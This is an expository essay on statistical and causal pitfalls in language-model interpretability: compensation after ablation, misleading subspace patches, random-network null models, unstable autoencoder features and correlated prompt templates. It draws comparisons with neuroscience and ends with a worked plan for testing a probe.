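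They also built a detection direction from the model's output vocabulary by contrasting openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". Deleting this direction barely changed the predicted next word, and they describe the signal as "invisible to the output mapping". But the direction had a cosine of only 0.11 with the mean difference, so deleting one would leave almost all of the other in place, and the model could still have used the information. The result shows that one direction is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of the information.

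Another model that Galeone and colleagues tested supports the weaker reading. Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about invented things, although the angle between its detection and refusal directions was similar. They take this as evidence that detecting and refusing are separate processes. But the model answered questions about real things, so some information about which things were real must have reached its output by a route they hadn't measured.

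Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction partly closed the gap in Gemma. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler fabrications, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. This shows that the combined direction can change behaviour, but not that the model was combining the two directions badly before. A single direction both detected and controlled a different behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in formatting marks.

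Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a variable than whether a brain does, because they can delete one direction from a model's activation and rerun the same prompt. Experimenters cannot remove one activity pattern from V1 without changing others. Redundancy is still a problem in models, because a variable may be available along many directions, and deleting all of them removes other information too.

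### Later layers that compensate

Disabling part of a model can change what later parts do. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues switched off single attention layers, which move information between tokens, and found that a later attention layer often compensated. Late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that models also compensate when researchers disable a single attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. This compensation was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts and sometimes overshot.

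A network can compensate for a missing part without having a spare copy of it. Suppose an answer reaches the late layers with a score of 4, including 2 from one head, and the late layers subtract half of whatever score they receive. The final score is 2. Without the head, the late layers receive 2 and the final score is 1. Removing the head takes away 2 but lowers the final score by only 1, because the late layers now subtract 1 instead of 2.

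Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation to the model's last normalisation step, which rescales the whole activation to a standard size. Suppose an activation has a component of 6 towards the correct answer, 3 of it from the head, and a component of 8 in other directions. Its length is 10, so rescaling it to a length of 1 gives a component of 0.6 towards the answer. Without the head, the component is 3 and the length is 8.5, so rescaling gives 0.35, compared with 0.3 if the length had stayed at 10. The rescaling has made up 17% of the loss without any other part of the model changing its contribution.

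The closest parallel in the brain to a language model's compensation for an intervention is in mouse motor cortex, where one hemisphere restored the other's activity after the other was briefly silenced. But some of the recovery in animals takes hundreds of trials and may involve learning. A language model's weights stay fixed during these experiments, so all the compensation happens within one forward pass and none carries over to the next run.

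Researchers can also record every later component and hold it at its original value. In the first example, if the late layers kept subtracting 2, the final score would fall by 2, which is what the head normally contributes, rather than by 1, which is the effect of removing the head when later layers are free to change. Silencing a brain area usually shows only how the brain behaves without that area. But holding later components fixed also creates combinations of activations that the model would never produce by itself.

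### Patches that act through an unused path

Such combinations can mislead researchers who patch one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation, a problem Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023.

A component with two units is enough to show this. Unit 1 has the value 1 for baseball sentences and −1 for animal sentences, but nothing later in the model responds to it. Unit 2 strongly affects the output but is always 0. The model uses some other component to tell the two meanings apart. A researcher patches the direction in which both units rise together, replacing the value along that direction in the animal run with the value from the baseball run.

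| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal run | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal run after patching the shared direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal run after patching both units completely | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The patch changes the output by turning a difference in unit 1, which the model doesn't use, into activity in unit 2 that never occurs naturally. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model stores the meaning in this direction, because the direction separates the two kinds of sentence and patching it changes the output. The last row reveals the mistake, since patching the whole component has no effect. The risk is greatest when researchers use training to find the direction that changes the output most, because the training may find an unused path like this one.

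Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition can also classify explanations most researchers would accept as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply is a reason not to dismiss every patch that combines an active direction with an inactive one, but such patches still need checking, because the example above would mislead anyone who relied on the patch alone.

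Jazayeri and Afraz warned that stimulating one of two neurons that normally fire together can exaggerate its role. This kind of problem is far easier to check for in a model, where a researcher can measure how much each unit varies over thousands of sentences, patch each part of an activation separately and then the whole, and see which later components respond. But with thousands of dimensions, each unit's value can be within its usual range even when the combination never normally occurs.

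### Pushing activations off their usual course

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, borrowed a different kind of perturbation from neuroscience. Neuroscientists often track a population's activity as a path through its space of possible states, then push it off the path to see whether it returns. Fernando and Guitchounts treated depth in Llama 3.1 8B as time. They recorded the residual stream twice in each of the 32 layers and summarised it by its first two principal components.

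They then moved the activation for one sentence to points on a grid across that two-dimensional space. The activation tended to return towards its usual path after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23. It often ended up far away after changes at the input to the first layer, and changes at the last layer had an even larger effect. The researchers suggest that the model has "stable computational channels" that correct errors.

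That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The experiment used a single sentence, and a change at the last layer leaves almost no layers in which to recover. Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the activation by rebuilding it from the two components alone, which replaced its other 4,094 dimensions with their averages. This removes most of what distinguishes one sentence from another, so it is a much larger change than a push along two directions. An activation can also return to the usual path in those two dimensions while remaining far from it in the others, so the path alone can't show whether the model would predict the same next word.

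The comparison with attractors in the brain is also loose. A recurrent circuit applies the same connections repeatedly, so its activity can settle into a stable pattern. Each layer of Llama has its own weights and acts once, so activity has no fixed pattern to settle into. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that moving activations this way may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest swapping in activations from other text instead, which would keep the activation realistic. Comparing the model's predictions before and after would show whether the recovery matters.

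### Principles for inferring mechanisms

Hu and colleagues draw on both fields to propose how researchers should infer mechanisms from results like these. They list five principles and a starting rule about measurement.

| Principle | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| Results depend on the measurement | Check how far the conclusion depends on the method, such as the way of patching or the score |
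| The object of explanation is a hypothesis | Test whether neurons, features, circuits or whole populations best explain the behaviour, instead of assuming one |
| A model may not use what it represents | Remove or change the information and see whether later computation changes as expected |
| An effect doesn't reveal a role | Say what operation the component performs, then predict what should change, when and where, and what should not |
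| Roles don't reveal the organisation | Find out how the components depend on one another, for instance by disabling them separately and together |
| Explanations should cover more than one case | Find what stays the same across conditions and models, and revise the object of explanation if necessary |

Hu and colleagues don't intend these as steps to complete in order, and a single study might address only one or two. They report no new experiments and support the proposal with cases in which researchers drew too strong a conclusion or a further test distinguished between two explanations.

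The advice about roles is probably the most useful, because it would catch errors that the advice about use would miss. In the patching example, the researcher changes the information and the output changes as expected, so the direction passes the test for use. To make a claim about roles, the researcher would have to specify which unit carries the meaning and which later component reads it. The researcher would then predict that patching unit 1 alone changes the output, but patching it has no such effect.

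Removing information can also give a false negative. Deleting one of several directions that carry the same variable may have no effect, as could have happened in Gemma, and later layers may compensate for the deletion. Hu and colleagues discuss compensation but don't say how thoroughly a researcher must remove a variable before concluding that the model doesn't use it. They also don't require interventions to keep activations within their natural range, which would have helped in the patching example.

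The search for what stays the same has a different weakness. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a model's algorithm can persist when the components that carry it out change, and that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features within similar subspaces. A more abstract description is reasonable in such cases, but for tasks where each sentence template has its own circuit, a researcher could always find one vague enough to cover all the templates. To test such a description, the researcher would need to choose it first and then use it to predict what an intervention will do in a template nobody has analysed.

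Hu and colleagues also separate discoveries about a model from discoveries about what the model represents. The same caution applies to the networks fitted to recordings from mouse motor cortex, because the way these networks respond to perturbation still needs testing in mice.

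## How interpretability can avoid finding structure that is not there

An interpretability method can produce a convincing result from a network that has learned nothing. Neuroscientists faced the same problem in 2009, when one team found apparent brain activity in a dead fish and another showed how researchers can create an effect by choosing where to look for it.

### A dead salmon and a circular test

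Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume). Sixteen voxels, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity, passed a threshold that pure noise passes once in 1,000 tests.

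Noise alone should produce about 8,064 × 0.001 = 8 such voxels. Sixteen isn't surprising, because the image processing blurs neighbouring voxels together, so false positives come in clumps. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections, and no voxels passed either. They later reported that 74% of brain-scanning studies in one leading journal in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests, but only 21% of those at a conference poster session had.

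The same arithmetic applies to language models. Someone who tests 16,384 sparse autoencoder features for a link with truthfulness at the salmon study's threshold should expect about 16 false positives.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent circular analysis, in which a researcher uses the same data to select something and to measure it. Suppose none of 1,000 units distinguishes two conditions, and each unit's measured difference has a standard error of 1. The ten largest differences will average about 2.7. A researcher who treats those ten units as if they had been chosen in advance will calculate a standard error of 1/√10 = 0.32 for their average, so the result will appear to be more than eight standard errors from zero. In new data, the differences for the same ten units will average about zero.

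*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated the problem by running widely used analyses on noise. A web page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a related simulation with four conditions, A to D, in which A and B had equal effects. Selecting a region because it responded more to A than to D made A look significantly stronger than B in the same data, because the selection favoured places where noise had raised the response to A. Selecting the region with independent data removed the false difference.

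Repeating a prompt exactly doesn't protect interpretability researchers from finding structure that is not there, because their averages still depend on which prompts they sampled. Choosing the best layer for a probe is a common example. With 100 test sentences and no information to find, a layer's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard error of 5 percentage points. If 32 layers gave independent scores, the best would typically reach about 60%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. Testing the chosen layer on a fresh set of sentences would remove it.

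### Complete data from a microprocessor

Recording everything does not guarantee that researchers will avoid such mistakes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it started up three video games. They then analysed the complete recording with standard neuroscience methods. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results.

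Disabling transistors one at a time stopped all three games in 1,560 cases and only one game in 186. Those 186 transistors carry out small operations that any program might need, though a neuroscientist might conclude from this result that they were specialised for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five examples in the paper had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring influence from the timing of activity found some real connections between parts of the chip and missed others. Breaking the activity of the whole chip into six components recovered its clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, which are real signals but don't explain how the chip computes.

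More data could not have helped, because none of the analyses looked for the hierarchy of operations an engineer would use to explain the chip. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes numbers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates. The games also used many operations at once, so disabling a transistor couldn't isolate any of them. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had controlled which code was running, or had known to look for adders.

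Results from a chip may not apply to brains, because neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and brains are more redundant and can reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. This is a fair challenge to anyone relying on the methods, but it isn't evidence that the methods fail on brains.

Trained networks differ from chips too. Their parts acquire their functions gradually during training instead of from an engineer's plan, and many variables lie along directions that a linear probe can read. Researchers can also choose prompts that isolate one operation, as Jonas and Kording recommended. The chip study shows that complete recordings aren't enough, but because of these differences, researchers can't use it to predict how well a given method will work on a language model. To find that out,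 they need to try the method on networks where they already know the answer, and the easiest of these to make is one with random weights.

### Dead salmons in language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. Some principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could partly predict this too.

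The correlations were individually weak, so correcting for multiple tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the activations do contain relevant information. A random network transforms the words in a sentence but preserves information about them, so a probe can still learn which activation patterns go with "terrible" and which with "superb". Its success doesn't show that the network has learned about sentiment.

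The proposed solution is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101 = 0.04.

With this test, probes for sentiment in the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but their results were not distinguishable from those on 100 random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech gave distinguishable results only in the middle layers. A third experiment predicted the locations of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to 38%, while the final layers of the trained model clearly beat the random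 ones.

Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Averaging over a sentence favours information already in its individual words, and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one random network in twenty would pass the test, so anyone who tests every layer still has to correct for the number of tests.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same concern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A second language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used the explanation to judge which words activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random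 networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when each occurrence of a token was given a new random vector.

A random network normally gives "baseball" the same initial vector every time, so a feature can respond to that word, and "the word baseball" then explains the feature well. Most features from random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, but the explanation scores did not reflect this difference.

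Other results are more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the scores separated trained from random one-layer models well, and Heap and colleagues found that random networks scored relatively poorly when the model was small. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained language models than in random ones, not that they find nothing more.

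### Which null model answers which question

A random network is one kind of null model. Others remove different things, so passing one test doesn't mean passing the rest.

| Null model | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe be this accurate by fitting chance patterns? | The information may come from the words alone |
| Random weights throughout | Did training add anything to what the architecture preserves from the text? | The gain may come entirely from the embeddings |
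| Random layers with trained embeddings | Did the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? | The model may not use what they added |
| Random directions of equal size | Would any change this large have the same effect on the output? | Most random directions may matter little to the model |
| Partly trained checkpoints | When did the structure appear, and did the behaviour appear with it? | Both may have the same cause |

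A weak null model makes almost any result look impressive. Random directions are often too weak a baseline, so differences between real activations make a better comparison. Randomly rotating the activations is a useful control for claims about individual units, because it mixes the units together. It can't test an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights the same way gives the same results.

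The best null model also includes what researchers already know. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that many studies test speculative ideas without such a benchmark and so present existing knowledge as a discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. For a probe that reads sentiment, the null model would include the known fact that words such as "terrible" predict bad reviews.

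### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Example with a probe |
|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or on uncorrected tests | Accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on new sentences |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A linear probe fails because the meaning depends on the product of two units |
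| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two probes read different units and are equally accurate |
| Mismatch: the measurement isn't what the claim is about | A researcher decodes a word's meaning and reports that the model uses it |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and mismatch. More data reduces estimation error, and a suitable null model can reveal many mismatches, but neither can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well.

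Several explanations of a network's behaviour can fit equally well for two reasons. The evidence may be too weak to choose between them, as when many different probes fit the same training sentences. The explanation is then underspecified, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. The behaviour may also be overdetermined, meaning that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce it. Researchers then need more informative interventions.

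Suppose a network copies its input, X, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every component outside it to 0.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
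| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the one with only B, and no general preference for simplicity can break it because the two components are interchangeable. Setting each component to 1 separately rules out every circuit except the one with both. This test works because we know where the duplicate is, but in a large network, finding the right interventions is much of the problem.

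Sparse autoencoder features are underspecified in this sense. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in another autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features, 42% were shared, and even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of the unshared features had good explanations, so a feature that makes sense to a person may still not reappear in another autoencoder.

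The instability depends on the autoencoder and how it is trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older training method that penalises total activation. Earlier studies using that method had reported more than 90% overlap in GPT-2.

A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the disagreement between autoencoders comes from dividing up the same space in different ways. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one reappeared in about 75% of the others. Features that almost never reappeared were active less often than stable ones, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Yet the unstable features from different autoencoders covered much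 the same region of activation space.

Two autoencoders can learn different features that span the same space. Suppose one learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The largest cosine between features from the two sets is 2/3, so none of them match by the 0.7 rule, but both sets span the whole three-dimensional space. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data determine the space but not its axes. A researcher can still make claims about the space, but should be wary of claiming that an individual feature is a unit the model uses.

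Features that are stable across seeds still need the random-network test. A feature for the word "baseball" might reappear in every autoencoder yet reflect only the word itself.

### From one model to others

A stable result may still hold for only one model, so a claim about language models in general needs evidence from several. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five properties of a component that could carry over from one model to another: what it does, when it develops in training, where it is in the model, how it connects to other components, and where it lies in the space of weights.

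Trott compared when and where attention heads that focus on the previous token emerge, using nine training seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in every size, somewhat earlier in larger models, but their positions varied much more. A claim that such heads appear early in training therefore generalises better than a claim that a particular head is in layer 3. Trott measured where the heads direct attention, which doesn't establish that they play the same role in each model. Previous-token heads are also simple and useful to almost any language model, so more specialised components may generalise less well.

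### Many prompts, few templates

Testing whether a finding generalises to new prompts can mislead when the prompts are too similar. A researcher who fills one template with 100 different names has 100 prompts but perhaps only a few independent pieces of evidence, because anything unusual about the template affects them all.

Neuroscientists make a similar mistake, called pseudoreplication, when they record many neurons from each of a few animals and treat every neuron as independent. Treating trials as independent when neural activity drifts slowly across them is another form of it. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%.

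The formula for averaging correlated neurons in MT also gives the uncertainty in a probe's accuracy when prompts are correlated. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of 1,000 prompts, 100 from each of 10 templates. If its successes on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of a template's average is 0.7/100 + 0.3 = 0.307 of the variance for one prompt. Each template is therefore equivalent to about 3.3 independent prompts, and all ten to about 33. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, not the 2.5 that 1,000 independent prompts would give.

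Writing more prompts from the same templates would barely help. But spreading a total of 1,000 prompts across 100 templates, with 10 from each, would make them as informative as about 270 independent prompts.

### A plan for testing one probe

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a language model represents whether "bat" means sports equipment or an animal and uses that information to predict the next words. The numbers in this example are invented.

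The researcher writes 60 templates that can each produce either meaning, and makes 50 sentences from each template, 25 for each meaning. The researcher uses 30 templates to train the probe, 10 to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights, and 20 for a single final test. Splitting by sentence instead would put sentences from the same template in both the training and test sets.

On the final test, the probe is right 84% of the time. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across the 20 templates, so the standard error is 12/√20 = 2.7 points and the 95% interval is about 78% to 90%. Treating the 1,000 sentences as independent would give an interval of 82% to 86%.

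The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on 100 copies of the model with trained embeddings and random layers. Their accuracy averages 71% and peaks at 77%. None matches the trained model, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Training the layers added about 13 points. This gain is the figure to report, with an interval of 8 to 18 points from comparing the trained and random networks template by template. The other 21 points above chance come from information that random layers preserve. To check the method, the researcher also shuffles the training labels, which should reduce accuracy to about 50%.

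To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher computes the mean difference in activation between the two meanings in the training templates. In each animal sentence from the test templates, the researcher replaces the activation's component along the direction of this difference with the component from a matching baseball sentence. Beforehand, the researcher writes down the prediction that the model's preference for "innings" over "wings" will rise while its choice between singular and plural verbs stays the same.

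| Change to the activation at "bat" | Shift towards "innings" |
|---|---|
| Component along the mean difference | 1.2 (interval across templates: 0.8 to 1.6) |
| Random directions, equal size | 0.1 |
| Differences between sentences with the same meaning, equal size | 0.2 |
| Whole activation | 2.0 |

The verbs don't change, and the direction has a far larger effect than either control. Patching the whole activation also works, so the single direction is less likely to be acting through a path the model doesn't normally use. The researcher can claim that this direction affects how the model continues sentences like these, though other directions may carry the same information.

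If the probe had worked better on the trained network than on random ones, but the intervention had shown no effect, the researcher could claim only that training made the meaning easier to read. If the probe had worked equally well on both, the researcher would not have evidence even for that. To extend a claim to other models, the researcher would have to repeat the plan with different seeds and sizes, choosing the layer again each time.
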